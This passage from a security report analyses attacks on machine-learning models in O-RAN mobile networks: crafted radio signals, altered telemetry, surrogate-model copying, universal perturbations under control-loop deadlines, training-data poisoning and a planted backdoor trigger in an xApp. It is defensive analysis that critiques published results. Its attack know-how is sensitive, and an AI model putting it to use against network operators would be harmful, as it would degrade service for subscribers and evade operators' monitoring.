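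Some models take measurements of radio signals as input, rather than the signals themselves. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, studied an xApp that decides which cell serves each phone, based on the signal power that phones report. In a simulation with 6 cells and 50 phones, the xApp raised the coverage rate (the data rate that 95 percent of users exceed) by 54 percent compared with assigning each phone to its strongest cell. The goal of the attack was to crowd as many phones as possible into a few cells.

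The team compared attackers with different access and knowledge. An attacker who could edit the model's inputs, such as the owner of a malicious xApp, cut the coverage rate by about 48 percent, to below that of the simple rule. An attacker outside the network could only disturb the phones' measurements. With a budget of 9 dB, she cut the coverage rate by about 13 percent if she knew the model and about 10 percent if she knew only its architecture. At larger budgets, the loss reached 25 percent. Disturbing only 10 of the 50 phones, with a budget of 20 dB, still cut the rate by 15 percent.

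The gap between 13 and 10 percent is small even though the second attacker prepared her attack on a copy with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Much of the damage at 9 dB may therefore come from the size of the disturbance rather than its design. Testing random noise on the learned model would have settled this, but Balakrishnan and colleagues tested noise only on the simple rule. The noise raised the coverage rate, because near-random choices spread phones more evenly, but lowered the network's total capacity.

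The budget is also generous, allowing the attacker to change each reported power by up to 9 dB, separately for every pair of phone and cell. A transmitter that raises the noise at a phone by 9 dB would lower a signal-to-noise reading by about that much, but would barely change a reading of signal power. If the phone's signal is 20 dB above the noise, the transmission adds about 0.3 dB to the power reading, or changes it by at most about 3 dB if it is perfectly synchronized with the pilots. A single transmitter would also tend to disturb a phone's readings for several cells at once.

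*Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a 2024 conference paper by Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, tests an attack on a model that allocates radio capacity among 40 phones and four base stations. The model had learned by trial and error on data from a large network emulator. According to the paper, fake phones and jammers could feed it false signal and noise levels. But the experiment made small changes directly to the model's inputs, and the attacker knew the model. The data rate for video users fell about 30 percent, from 3.39 to 2.36 megabits per second. The largest loss was 40 percent, in the low-latency service, where the rate fell from only 0.05 to 0.03 megabits per second.

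The paper also reports a 77.74 percent decline in packet delivery, which it calculates by subtracting the rate under attack, 22.26 percent, from 100. The rate before the attack was 82.58 percent, so the actual decline was about 60 percentage points. The measure counts successful allocations of capacity, so it does not directly count lost packets. A simpler one-step attack left the rate almost unchanged at 82.01 percent, which suggests that the design of the perturbation mattered in this case. But the experiment involved no radio transmission and no comparison with noise of equal size, so it is evidence about the model and gives little evidence of whether a jammer would succeed.

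### When is a crafted signal worth the trouble?

Comparisons with jamming exist for only some of these functions, and the tests differ in how much of the radio path they include.

| Function | Test | Where the change entered | Result against noise of equal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural receiver (Saini and colleagues) | Simulation | At the receiving antennas | Same damage with a seventh of the power; no jammer aimed at the pilots |
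| Channel reports (Zhai and colleagues) | Simulation | Through the attacker's own channel | 26% loss of rate, against 9% for an aimed jammer |
| Beam selection (Kim and colleagues) | Simulation | Measured signal strengths | Better at very low power, comparable at high power |
| Fully learned link (Usama and colleagues) | Simulation | Added to the received signal | As much damage or more |
| Fully learned link (Chang and colleagues) | Software-defined radios, connection unspecified | Between the radios | No jammer in the listed results |
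| Choice of cell (Balakrishnan and colleagues) | Simulation | Reported signal power | Not tested on the learned model |
| Capacity allocation (Ergu and colleagues) | Simulation with emulator data | The model's inputs | Not tested |

An attacker who only wants to cut people off would rarely gain enough from a crafted signal to justify the effort. A phone transmits with at most about 0.2 watts. If the attacker sends noise with the same power, over the same frequencies and from the same distance to the base station, it arrives as strong as the phone's signal (0 dB). In the simulation by Saini and colleagues, noise at that level destroys nearly every block, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the receiver to send it. A crafted signal with a sevenfold power advantage over noise would let her stand about 1.75 times as far away, assuming that received power falls with the 3.5th power of distance,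 as it roughly does in built-up areas. Moving closer or buying an amplifier would be easier than obtaining the receiver's parameters.

On the link from base station to phone, the attacker competes with the station's transmitter. If the station used 40 watts for its pilots, the attack on channel reports would need 16 watts from 32 synchronised antennas. Moving closer to the phone would reduce this, to 16 milliwatts if her path were a thousand times better than the station's. An aimed jammer would benefit just as much from the shorter distance.

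Concealment is a better reason to craft a signal, because a perturbation at −10 dB raises the total received power by only about 0.4 dB, which normal channel variation would hide. The operator would still see the failed blocks, and the base station would probably respond with a slower, more robust transmission rate. The simulation held the rate fixed, so in a live network the attack might slow users' connections without breaking them. It is unknown how much of the attack's advantage over noise would remain at the slower rate.

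A crafted signal can also cause a specific wrong decision, which noise does only by chance. In the study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, the attack lowered the coverage rate but left the network's total capacity unchanged, so an operator who monitored only total capacity would have missed it. A jammer strong enough to harm the same users would normally reduce total capacity. An attacker who wanted to degrade service for some users over weeks, or to push traffic into one cell, might consider a crafted signal worth the preparation.

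All of these advantages depend on knowing the model or having a good copy of it. An attacker would have to steal the model of a neural receiver inside a closed base station, and Saini and colleagues did not test whether a perturbation designed for one of their receivers also defeats the other. With compressed channel reports, half of the model runs on the phone, so anyone who buys a phone with that feature has a copy of the compression network and could try to extract it. Much of the pilot design is also in the standards. This makes the knowledge that Zhai and colleagues assume more plausible than it would be for most models in a base station. 3GPP is still working on two-sided compression, so there is time to test the attack over the air and compare it with a jammer aimed at the same pilots before phones ship with the feature.

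## How do deadlines change the attack?

An attacker with a phone or a transmitter has to prepare blindly and in advance. An intruder who can read and change the controller's shared data could do better by tailoring a change to each new record. But she has to finish before the victim application reads that record, which leaves her from a few milliseconds to several hours, depending on the O-RAN control loop.

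### The time an attacker really has

In each round of a control loop, the network collects telemetry and stores it, a model reads it, and the controller sends the resulting decision to the base station. The attacker has to notice the new record, compute a change and write the altered version back. If these steps take s, c and w seconds, and the victim reads the record W seconds after the network stores it, she succeeds only if

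s + c + w < W.

W is shorter than the loop's official deadline because much of the loop has already run before the record exists. Chiejina and colleagues timed each step for the two versions of their interference detector, an xApp that must act within a second.

| Step | Spectrogram version | Measurement version |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data from the base station | 272.0 ms | 52.39 ms |
| Forward them for processing | 132.68 ms | 0.02 ms |
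| Process and store them | 97.02 ms | 1.07 ms |
| Run the model | 44.03 ms | 2.35 ms |
| Send the decision | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Total | 545.7 ms | 55.84 ms |

The spectrogram loop takes 546 ms and finishes about 454 ms before its deadline, but the attacker has only the time between when a spectrogram is stored in the database and when the victim reads it. The first 502 ms pass before the spectrogram is stored, and the 44 ms of model time begin after the victim has read it. Chiejina and colleagues did not measure the gap between storing and reading. If a new spectrogram arrived every half second and the victim read the latest one on its own half-second timer, the gap would average a quarter of a second. An application that read each spectrogram on arrival would leave the attacker almost no time.

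An rApp that cleans measurements for other applications avoids this race because they wait for its output. It only has to keep the extra delay small enough to go unnoticed.

In a slow loop, one cell's data might arrive every 15 minutes, which leaves the attacker time for almost any computation. The difficulty is the number of cells, since an rApp may manage thousands.

Time also limits what she can change when a model reads a history. Each input to the measurement version of the detector covers 15 time windows and repeats 14 of them from the previous input. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil, in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, study attackers in this position, who face overlapping inputs and a past they cannot alter. Suppose the victim keeps its own copy of earlier windows, and let dₙ be the attacker's change to the four measurements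 in window n. The input at that moment contains the changes

dₙ₋₁₄, dₙ₋₁₃, …, dₙ.

To show the model the same prepared pattern at every reading, the attacker has to make the same change to every window. This reduces the pattern from 60 free numbers to four, and it takes 15 windows, or 7.5 to 15 seconds at the detector's sampling rate, to fill the input. The restriction disappears if the victim rereads all 15 windows from a database that the attacker can edit. It also doesn't apply to spectrograms, because each one covers a new 10 ms of signal.

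### Copying a model by watching it

The intruder in the attack by Gajjar and colleagues can watch an application at work and alter its inputs. According to their July 2026 slides, she has no access to the model's architecture, gradients or training data, and she may not query it. The ban on queries applies mainly while she prepares the attack. Once she starts altering records, she can see whether the decisions change, so each attempt works as a query, though it also risks discovery.

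The attacker first records the victim's inputs and decisions. For the spectrogram detector, Gajjar and colleagues collected 3,000 spectrograms and the victim's decision on each. This would take 25 minutes at two spectrograms a second, the rate their timing results imply. For the measurement version, they used 1,455 records, or 12 to 24 minutes of observation.

She then trains several neural networks to reproduce the recorded decisions, stops training each one when it no longer improves on held-out data, and keeps the one that matches the victim's decisions most often. The candidates included standard image-recognition networks (DenseNet, ResNet and MobileNet) and a single-layer network. DenseNet matched the victim's decisions on 99.6 percent of ordinary spectrograms, and the single-layer network on 62.3 percent.

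The fifth candidate, "Base", has the same architecture as the victim. Gajjar and colleagues trained it on the victim's decisions, like the others, and it agreed with the victim 98.9 percent of the time. It therefore represents an attacker who has learned or guessed the victim's design but not its parameters, usually called a grey-box attacker. Gajjar and colleagues call it the best case for a black-box attack in their xApp experiments, but treat the corresponding model as white-box for the rApp.

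With a surrogate in hand, the attacker can fit a change to each input. The fastest method takes one step. It computes how the surrogate's error would respond to a small change in each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the surrogate's error and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the input. Other methods repeat this kind of step or search for the smallest change that works, which takes longer.

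She can also prepare one universal perturbation u for all inputs. It has to stay within the budget and change the decision on most of them:

‖u‖ ≤ ε, with M(x + u) ≠ M(x) for at least a share 1 − ζ of inputs x,

where ζ is the share of failures she accepts. The method works through recorded inputs one by one. Where the current pattern fails, it adds the smallest change that fools the surrogate on that input, then trims the total back to the budget. For the rApp, which has more than two possible decisions, Gajjar and colleagues used a targeted version that pushes every input towards one chosen decision.

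An attacker computes a universal perturbation before the attack. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, reports that this takes tens to thousands of passes through the model and requires no further computation afterwards, but that the perturbation has a weaker effect on each input. *ROOM* (2022) explains that the effect is weaker because an attacker who does all the work offline makes no use of what she observes during the attack.

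Researchers had already used universal perturbations to meet a deadline outside telecommunications. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, 2021) attacked programs that play Atari games and receive a new frame every 16.7 ms. A universal perturbation took about 1.8 ms and could ruin the programs' play completely, whereas some earlier attacks were too slow to meet the deadline.

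### Which calculations miss the deadline?

On the O-RAN testbed, computing a single-step perturbation took 1.41 seconds with MobileNet and 4 seconds with DenseNet. Gajjar and colleagues conclude that the attacker would miss 64.5 percent of the spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5 percent with DenseNet. Multi-step methods were even slower.

Both percentages follow from a new picture arriving every half second. Eight pictures arrive in the 4 seconds the attacker takes to change one, so she misses seven out of eight. The victim has probably read even the remaining one by the time she finishes changing it. She would then have to write the altered old picture over the newest one, and replaying an old picture of a clean channel would be simpler.

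The measured times reflect the surrogates and the software more than the deadline. MobileNet is a compact network designed for phones, and a modern server should compute one gradient on a 128 by 128 pixel image in far less than 1.4 seconds. Much of that time may be software overhead that a more careful attacker could remove. A smaller surrogate would also help. The victim's own network needs 44 ms for a prediction, and a gradient usually takes two or three times as long, so a copy with the same architecture could produce a one-step change in roughly 0.1 to 0.15 seconds. That might fit into the average gap of a quarter of a second.

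The white-box attack by Chiejina and colleagues computed its changes on the victim's small network while the loop was running, and it lowered throughput even with five steps. This suggests that a one-second deadline rules out changes fitted with a large, slow surrogate, but not every change fitted to its input. Knowing the victim's architecture also saves time, because the attacker then knows that a small copy is enough.

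### What lost knowledge and lost time cost

The first set of results from Gajjar and colleagues lets us separate the two handicaps. The table gives the spectrogram detector's accuracy after attacks with ε = 0.2, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

| Surrogate | Change fitted to each input | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Base (the victim's architecture) | 5.8% | 72.9% |
| DenseNet (a different architecture) | 66.2% | 89.2% |

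An attacker who knows the architecture and has unlimited time makes the detector wrong almost every time. If she doesn't know the architecture, the detector's accuracy rises by 60 points to 66.2 percent. If she also doesn't have time to tailor each change, accuracy rises another 23 points to 89.2 percent, and the detector works nearly as well as it did before the attack.

Limiting the attacker's time first raises accuracy by 67 points, and then withholding the architecture adds only 16. Each handicap weakens the attack a lot on its own and less when the attacker already has the other, so it would be wrong to conclude that knowledge matters almost three times as much as time.

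Part of the apparent weakening of the attack under a deadline also comes from how the experiment limits the attacker. The budget ε caps the change to any one pixel. A fitted one-step attack changes every pixel by nearly ε, and its average change at ε = 0.2 was 0.194 with DenseNet. The universal pattern's average change was 0.064. When the attacker raised ε to 0.5, the pattern's average change rose to 0.159, still below the fitted attack's 0.194, and the detector's accuracy fell to 37.3 percent. At a similar average change, the universal pattern thus did much more damage than the fitted attack.

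Gajjar and colleagues say the universal pattern did better with every surrogate, by 3.9 points on average. That average leaves out Base, for which the fitted change was far better, leaving the victim 5.8 percent accurate against 35.8 percent for the universal pattern. With Base included, the fitted changes come out slightly ahead. ResNet is also an exception, so the universal pattern did better only with DenseNet, MobileNet and the single-layer network. A fitted change may exploit fine details of the surrogate that a victim with another architecture does not share, while a universal pattern has to rely on something common to many inputs, which both models are more likely to have learned. If so, preparing in advance weakens the attack a lot when the attacker has a good copy of the victim, but only a little when the copy is poor.

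Raising ε to 0.5 is drastic, since it amounts to half the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nothing in the database prevents a change that large, but it would be far easier to notice than the 0.03 change already visible in Chiejina and colleagues' spectrograms.

#### Does the attack match a white-box attack?

Gajjar and colleagues call their attack "on par" with white-box attacks in all the scenarios they considered. The white-box attack by Chiejina and colleagues reduced the detector's accuracy to 0 at ε = 0.1. At the same budget, the attack by Gajjar and colleagues, using DenseNet, left accuracy at 87.2 percent with changes fitted to each input and 98.8 percent with a universal pattern. Each team recorded its own data, with different jammer settings and image formats, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is too large for these differences alone to explain.

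Gajjar and colleagues directly compared white-box and black-box attacks and found a difference of only 0.09 in ε, but their other results imply a wider gap. They count an attack as successful when accuracy falls to 50 percent, the level of random guessing. Interpolation between the budgets they tested puts that point at about ε = 0.06 for fitted changes through Base and about 0.43 for universal patterns through DenseNet. A real white-box attacker would presumably do at least as well as one with Base. The average change per pixel is about 0.055 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. That gap is close to 0.09, so the published difference may refer to the average change, but even then the black-box attacker alters the picture two and a half times as much.

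The claim is more convincing if narrowed to say that an intruder who only watches can defeat the detector when nobody limits how far she changes the data. The live test supports this narrower claim. With a universal pattern prepared using MobileNet, the detector failed to recognise the jammer, the base station kept a fixed rate, and throughput fell while errors rose. Changes fitted to each input using the same surrogate had less effect, because the attacker was often too late and the detector sometimes classified the signal correctly. Gajjar and colleagues report these effects as distributions and give no average loss of throughput.

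MobileNet's pattern left accuracy at 59.8 percent even at ε = 0.5, but it may still have hidden most jammers, which could explain why it worked so well live. In a test set that is half jammed and half clean, a pattern that made every picture look clean would cause the detector to miss every jammer and still leave accuracy at 50 percent. If all of the 40.2 percent of errors were missed jammers, the detector would have missed four out of five. The reported accuracy does not separate missed jammers from false alarms.

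### A slow loop with many cells

The second victim is an rApp that switches cells off to save power. Each sector has one coverage cell, which reaches far, and two capacity cells, which add throughput nearby. A small neural network looks at the share of radio capacity in use in these cells and their neighbours, then chooses one of six actions: switching the first capacity cell, the second, or both on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked this model using 40 days of data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes.

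Here an attacker has time to fit a change to each input if she targets only a few cells. With DenseNet and a multi-step method, changing 500 inputs took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker with one machine could change about 250 inputs between two rounds of data. Gajjar and colleagues argue that the time may become impractical for thousands of cells, but she could divide the work among more machines or attack only the sectors that matter to her. The universal pattern removes the limit because she can add it to any number of inputs at once.

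Slow loops also delay the attacker by giving her fewer examples to learn from. One sector produces 96 decisions a day, so collecting 3,000 examples, the number used against the spectrogram detector, would take a month. To collect them faster, she has to watch many sectors at once, which is easy for an application with access to the whole region's telemetry and hard for one that sees a single site.

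The ranking of the surrogates differed between the two victims. The table shows how often each surrogate agreed with its victim on ordinary inputs and how well a universal pattern prepared on that surrogate worked at ε = 0.5. For the rApp, success means that the victim took the specific wrong action the attacker had chosen.

| Surrogate | Agreement with xApp | xApp accuracy under attack | Agreement with rApp | Success against rApp |
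|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.9% | 35.8% | 99.8% | 78.6% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 37.3% | 99.4% | 32.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 59.8% | 99.6% | 68.8% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 76.4% | 99.8% | 59.1% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 72.0% | 84.5% | 32.7% |

Agreement between the surrogate and its target is a weak guide to the strength of the attack. ResNet copied the xApp almost perfectly, yet its pattern did the least harm, less than even the single-layer network's, although that network barely beat guessing. Two models can give the same answers on ordinary inputs and still differ on inputs that the attacker has altered. An intruder who chooses by agreement, as the method prescribes, would pick the best of the realistic surrogates against the xApp but only the second best against the rApp. The single-layer copy's modest success may also mean that changes this large do some damage whatever their design.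 Gajjar and colleagues do not report a test with random noise of the same size, which would settle this.

The effect was measured on an emulated network of three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack switched off two capacity cells at the busiest time, and their users moved to the coverage cell above them. Each coverage cell normally served 10 phones and each capacity cell up to 55, so a coverage cell could suddenly have several times as many phones to serve. Downlink throughput dropped sharply. This result depends on users having few other cells nearby, since in a dense city some of them could move to neighbouring sites.

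### Sustained attacks and lasting ones

A wrong decision lasts until the next one replaces it. If an interference detector reads new data every half second, an attacker who wants it to miss interference for an hour has to alter 7,200 records in a row, each before the detector reads it. If she misses one, the base station can correct its transmission rate until the next wrong decision. The power-saving rApp receives data every 15 minutes, so she needs to alter only four records to affect it for an hour. Gajjar and colleagues likewise find that attacks on fast loops have brief effects and need precise, continued timing, while changes to slow loops can persist and accumulate.

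More writes also raise the risk of discovery. An attacker who makes thousands of changes an hour leaves a trace with each one, and a universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every record, which a monitoring system could look for. An attacker on a slow loop can write rarely and choose when to do so.

*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) describes how such an attacker might stay hidden. A malicious rApp could push handover thresholds or load-balancing weights slightly in one direction for a long time, keeping the loss of service within the network's normal variation. Because the controller adjusts its policies based on the results it observes, a steady bias in those results can make its policies progressively worse without any single policy looking wrong. Riggio bases this on an analysis of the architecture and reports no experiments.

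A quiet attack may also serve the attacker better than a loud one, such as an outage that cuts off a town, which security staff would be handling within minutes. In the threat model of *C-RE-ACT* (2026), a proposed tool for investigating O-RAN faults, the attacker wants the operator to mistake her work for an ordinary fault and send it to the maintenance team instead of the security team. A subtle attack might cause 10 percent packet loss or 10 ms of extra delay, which congestion or a software bug could also produce.

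There is less evidence that small changes can mislead a slow model. Against the rApp, MobileNet's pattern produced the attacker's chosen wrong action in 1.2 percent of attempts at ε = 0.05, and some wrong action in 7.5 percent. At 96 decisions a day, the 7.5 percent rate is about seven wrong decisions per sector. But a small change is most likely to succeed when the model was already close to choosing the other action, such as when a cell was nearly quiet enough to switch off, and the wrong choice then does users little harm. Switching off a crowded cell at the busiest hour does the most harm, but it would normally take a much larger change to the recorded load, which an operator could compare with the number of connected phones.

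## Can an attacker corrupt the data a closed system learns from?

An attacker who poisons a model changes the data it will learn from. If she instead altered the model's input at decision time, she would have to beat the control loop's deadline, and she would do much better if she could see the model's answers. A poisoning attacker only has to act before the operator closes the training set, which may be weeks after the network records the data. She also does not need to query the model, because the network collects measurements whether or not she gets an answer.

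The attacker still cannot see the result, because any effect appears only after retraining, in a model that has also learned from everyone else's data. Kumar explains that targeted poisoning, which aims to cause wrong answers for a few chosen inputs, may take several rounds of watching the output and adjusting the changes. He therefore assigns it to people with access inside the base station. He expects an outsider to attack training more crudely, by flooding the system with data from a large number of fake phones.

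Researchers also use "poisoning" for attacks on live inputs. *KPI Poisoning* (2025) applies it to falsified performance measurements in the near-real-time control loop, which count as evasion in this report. According to the paper, the same attack can be both evasion and poisoning because the measurements later serve as training data.

### From the field to the next model

In 3GPP's loop, the training function also cleans the collected data and tests the new model before deployment, so someone could change what a model learns at any of several points. In the table, an insider is someone with working access to the operator's equipment, and a supplier is a firm that provides the model or an application.

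| Stage | Outsider | Insider | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Her own phones' traffic and reports; other phones' readings, by radio | Settings that decide what the network measures | Faulty or hostile phone software |
| Collection and storage | No access | Can edit or delete records | Can change whatever its application cleans or forwards |
| Selection and preparation | Cannot see the rules | Can choose the period, sites and labels | May write the rules |
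| Training and testing | No access, except through a compromised software library | Full control if the operator trains the model itself | Full control if the supplier trains it |
| Deployment | No access | Can install a different model if her rights allow it | Ships the model to every customer |
| Feedback | Her phones' reactions | Can edit records | Whatever its application reports |

Kumar's case study further divides attackers by what they can alter. The operator's own staff and its contractors can alter training data but not the model. The vendor's developers can alter the model and its code but not the field data, and the maintenance team can alter the data, the model and the code. Outsiders can alter only code, for example in an open-source library that the model depends on. Elsewhere in the thesis, however, Kumar says that someone outside the RAN can manipulate information before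 the base station collects it, and so control part of the training data. This later account is the correct one for a model that learns from phone measurements.

The share of the data an outsider controls depends on what each training record describes. If each record describes one phone, an outsider with ten phones supplies 5 percent of the records in a cell of 200 phones and 0.01 percent in a city of 100,000. If each record gives the load of a whole cell, the same phones can affect every record from that cell, but only by the traffic they add. An insider with write access to the data store, or a supplier whose rApp cleans the telemetry for other applications, could change all of the data, limited by the risk that someone notices.

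### Six devices in the training data

Apruzzese and colleagues tested whether a myopic attacker can poison the network slicing model that sorts connections into active and background ones. An operator would have to update such a model regularly, because its accuracy would otherwise decline as traffic changes. Altered traffic can therefore enter the training data without a break-in.

The attacker padded the packets of the same six devices as in the evasion test, which the paper puts at about 5 percent of the hosts in the campus recordings. The researchers replaced 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of these devices' connections in the training data with the padded versions, so that altered connections made up 1 to 5 percent of the training data. They then retrained the classifier and tested it on unaltered traffic from the entire network.

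Apruzzese and colleagues found that performance across the network began to fall once they had replaced at least half of the attacker's connections, or roughly 2.5 percent of the training data, an effect they call "not negligible". Padding packets only at decision time made the model misjudge the attacker's own connections, while poisoning also made it do worse on connections that nobody had altered.

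The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers trained a separate classifier on each of eight recordings, and they chose recordings in which the six devices produced a significant amount of traffic. An operator that trained one model on many days and sites would dilute the attacker's records much further. Active connections also make up under 5 percent of these data, so if many of them came from the six devices, the attacker's share of the active training examples was far above 5 percent. The attacker's share of hosts is uncertain too, since the paper elsewhere reports almost 300 internal hosts on the campus, and six would be only 2 percent of those.

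In another respect, the test may understate the risk, because the researchers used the dataset's documentation to label the padded connections correctly. A live operator would need some other source of labels. If it reused the old model's predictions, any padded connections that fooled the old model would be mislabelled in the new model's training data.

When a model is retrained continuously, a single false report can both distort its predictions as an input (evasion) and corrupt its training data (poisoning). This was true of the model that predicted channel quality from past reports, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

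### Poisoning a forecast with honest traffic

An attacker can also poison a forecasting model without sending any false reports. In a hypothetical example, an energy-saving model predicts a cell's evening load as a fixed multiple, b, of its afternoon load. The operator fits b to past days by least squares and switches the cell off if the forecast is below 40 megabits per second. Honest users need 50 megabits per second in both the afternoon and the evening, so b starts at 1.

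The attacker's ten phones now download 25 megabits per second every afternoon and stop before evening. On those days, the training data show a load of 75 followed by 50. If she does this on a share p of the training days, the fitted value becomes

b = (2500 + 1250p) / (2500 + 3125p).

After the operator retrains the model, the attacker stays away. The afternoon load returns to 50, and the model forecasts 50b for the evening. If she was present on every training day, the forecast is 33, and the network switches off a cell that is still needed to carry 50 megabits per second of traffic. The attack succeeds only if she was present on more than 40 percent of the training days. If she was present for one week of a twelve-week training period, the forecast would fall only to about 47, and the cell would stay on.

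A real forecaster would also use the time of day, longer histories and neighbouring cells, which would weaken the effect. If the operator fitted one model to 100 similar cells, an attack on one of them could not raise p above 1 percent. The operator would see after the first evening that the forecast was wrong, and the next retraining would correct the model. The example still shows that the attacker only needs to guess that the model extrapolates from the afternoon, without knowing its parameters or seeing its output.

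### A hidden trigger in an xApp

A backdoor requires more control, because the attacker has to teach the model to link a particular pattern to a particular action. In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) planted one in an xApp that divides a base station's radio capacity among three network slices. The xApp is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward rose with the share of requested capacity that each slice received. The training data was 73 hours of measurements from an emulated network, about 35.5 million observations.

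The attacker writes a trigger, a set of chosen telemetry values, into some of the training observations. She also alters the rewards so that the network learns to take her target action when the trigger appears. In this study, the target action was to give the mobile broadband slice the smallest allocation in the dataset, 3 of the station's 50 blocks of capacity.

Lacava and colleagues compared two published methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets waits until a training episode has ended and bases the change on what happened during it. Each method used two triggers. One used impossible values, such as a negative throughput. The other combined a number of connected phones and a power reading that are each within the normal range but never occur together in the clean data. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target action.

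| Training observations poisoned | SleeperNets, plausible trigger | SleeperNets, impossible trigger | TrojDRL, either trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | under 1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% | under 1% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% | under 1% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% | under 1% |

The backdoor thus needed the attacker to poison somewhere between 0.5 and 1 percent of the observations, and it failed when the attacker poisoned a quarter of them. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the altered values as irrelevant. Alternatively, heavy poisoning may have produced a useless model that always chose the target action, which no operator would deploy. The second explanation fits the numbers poorly unless the measure excludes such cases, since that model would also choose the target action when the trigger appeared.

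The plausible trigger worked no better than the impossible one, but it would be harder to catch because its values fall within normal ranges. A simple check for negative values would stop the impossible trigger.

The team then ran a poisoned xApp on a live controller in the emulator, with one phone downloading data. They activated the trigger about 21 seconds into the test, and the slice's allocation fell from around 30 blocks to 3. The phone's throughput dropped by 87 percent on average, recovering briefly whenever the trigger failed. The loss was this large mostly because the chosen action cut the slice's capacity to about a tenth. The test shows that the controller carried out the hidden command, but with only one phone, it gives little evidence of how the attack would affect a busy cell.

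#### Who could plant it, and who could set it off

The attacker in these tests is the firm that trains the xApp, with full access to the data, the rewards and the model, so it can poison as much of the data as it needs. It could write the same rule into the application's code, but a reviewer might find it there. A backdoor in a neural network's parameters is hard to see and has no effect in any acceptance test that lacks the trigger. In closed equipment, the vendor's developers have the same opportunity, and one release would carry the backdoor to every site. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, recommends that operators secure the whole training pipeline of an xApp as well as its live inputs.

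Someone also has to deliver the trigger while the xApp is running. Lacava and colleagues consider attackers who alter telemetry either on its way from the base station to the controller or in the controller's shared database. A subscriber has neither kind of access, but phones report the power reading in the plausible trigger, and anyone can raise the number of phones in a cell by bringing more. A supplier might therefore design a trigger that an accomplice could set off from the street, though the study did not test this.

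The study also leaves out the attacker who can alter the data but not the training process. Lacava and colleagues consider such an attacker unlikely, because O-RAN requires models to train offline before deployment and allows online training only for fine-tuning. But the rule does not restrict where the data come from, so an operator that trains offline on three months of field data still lets subscribers contribute to the training set. A better reason to doubt that this attacker would succeed is that she cannot alter the rewards directly, and the failure of TrojDRL shows how much an attack's success depends on altering them in the right way. Kumar likewise thinks that an outsider with compromised phones could attempt a backdoor but would find it much harder than an insider would.

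### Small networks and joint training

Dilution of poisoned data protects a small network less than a large one. *Exploring Multiclass Data Poisoning within an Industrial 5G Private Network*, a 2025 conference paper, poisoned 10, 15 and 20 percent of the data for four kinds of model in a private industrial network. All four made the network less stable instead of improving it, though neural networks were affected least. A few phones in a public network could not supply a tenth of the data, but in a factory with 200 connected devices, a single batch of 20 sensors from one manufacturer would be enough. The paper tested nothing below 10 percent, so it does not show whether poisoning 1 percent would also do harm.

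*FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment framework, rates a poisoning attack on beam hopping, a technique in which a transmitter points a limited number of beams at different areas in turn. Compromised phones add plausible, correctly labelled records to the retraining data. The attack scores 6.41, slightly above the 6.35 for an evasion attack prepared on a surrogate model. But this attacker watches how the system's decisions change during training and uses that to refine her records. A subscriber at a closed base station sees at most what happens to her own connection, so the score is too high for her case.

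In federated learning, many sites jointly train one model. Each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters, which the system combines. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) tested such a system for detecting anomalies among vehicles. The attacker flipped the labels of 25 to 100 percent of the training samples at selected nodes, and the errors spread over several hops to other nodes. The selected nodes were those that performed best on their own, and the paper concedes that a real attacker may not know which these are.

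Joint training can also give a small group of phones more weight than they would have if all the data were pooled. Suppose an operator trains across 100 cells with an average of 200 phones each, and an attacker brings ten phones to a quiet cell where 40 others are active. She supplies 20 percent of that cell's data. If the system weights every cell equally, her data get 0.2 percent of the weight in the combined model, compared with 0.05 percent if the operator had pooled all the records. Weighting each cell by its number of records would remove this advantage. A compromised site is a greater danger because it can send altered parameters without changing any data. The raw records that might reveal the alteration never leave the site.

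### Dilution, hidden selection and frozen models

In a public network, the main obstacle for an attacker is the number of honest users. If the 2.5 percent threshold from the campus experiment held elsewhere, an attacker would need about five phones in a cell with 200 others, but about 2,600 in a city with 100,000. The experiment gives no reason to expect the same threshold for other models, so these numbers show only how fast the number of phones needed grows. Research datasets make the required share look easier to reach than it is because they are small compared with the data a public network produces. In a day, one phone producing four records a second generates about one percent of the 35.5 million observations used for the poisoned xApp. At the same rate, 100,000 phones would generate the entire dataset in a minute and a half.

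No operator would keep all of that data, and an attacker cannot see what it keeps. The operator might sample a few cells, drop days with faults or discard unusual records, which are the easiest to remove. If it samples at random, the attacker's expected share of the training data stays the same, but if it trains on other cells or another month, her records have no effect. Kumar notes that cleaning the training data works best when the poison makes up a large part of it and less well against subtle changes, so an attacker with few phones may get past the filter but still not affect the model. Cleaning also takes computing power. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the energy that one defence against poisoning uses, but on small photographs rather than network data.

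Testing the retrained model before deployment can miss poisoning. If the operator sets aside part of the same field data for the test, both parts contain the poison, and the model may score well because it has learned the attacker's pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues could see the damage because their test data were clean. An operator would need test records from a period or place the attacker could not have reached.

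If the operator retrains often on recent data, the attacker needs to keep up her traffic for only a short time, but the damage disappears soon after she stops. If the training period is long and updates are rare, she has to keep this up for months without knowing when the period began, but a successful attack lasts until the next update.

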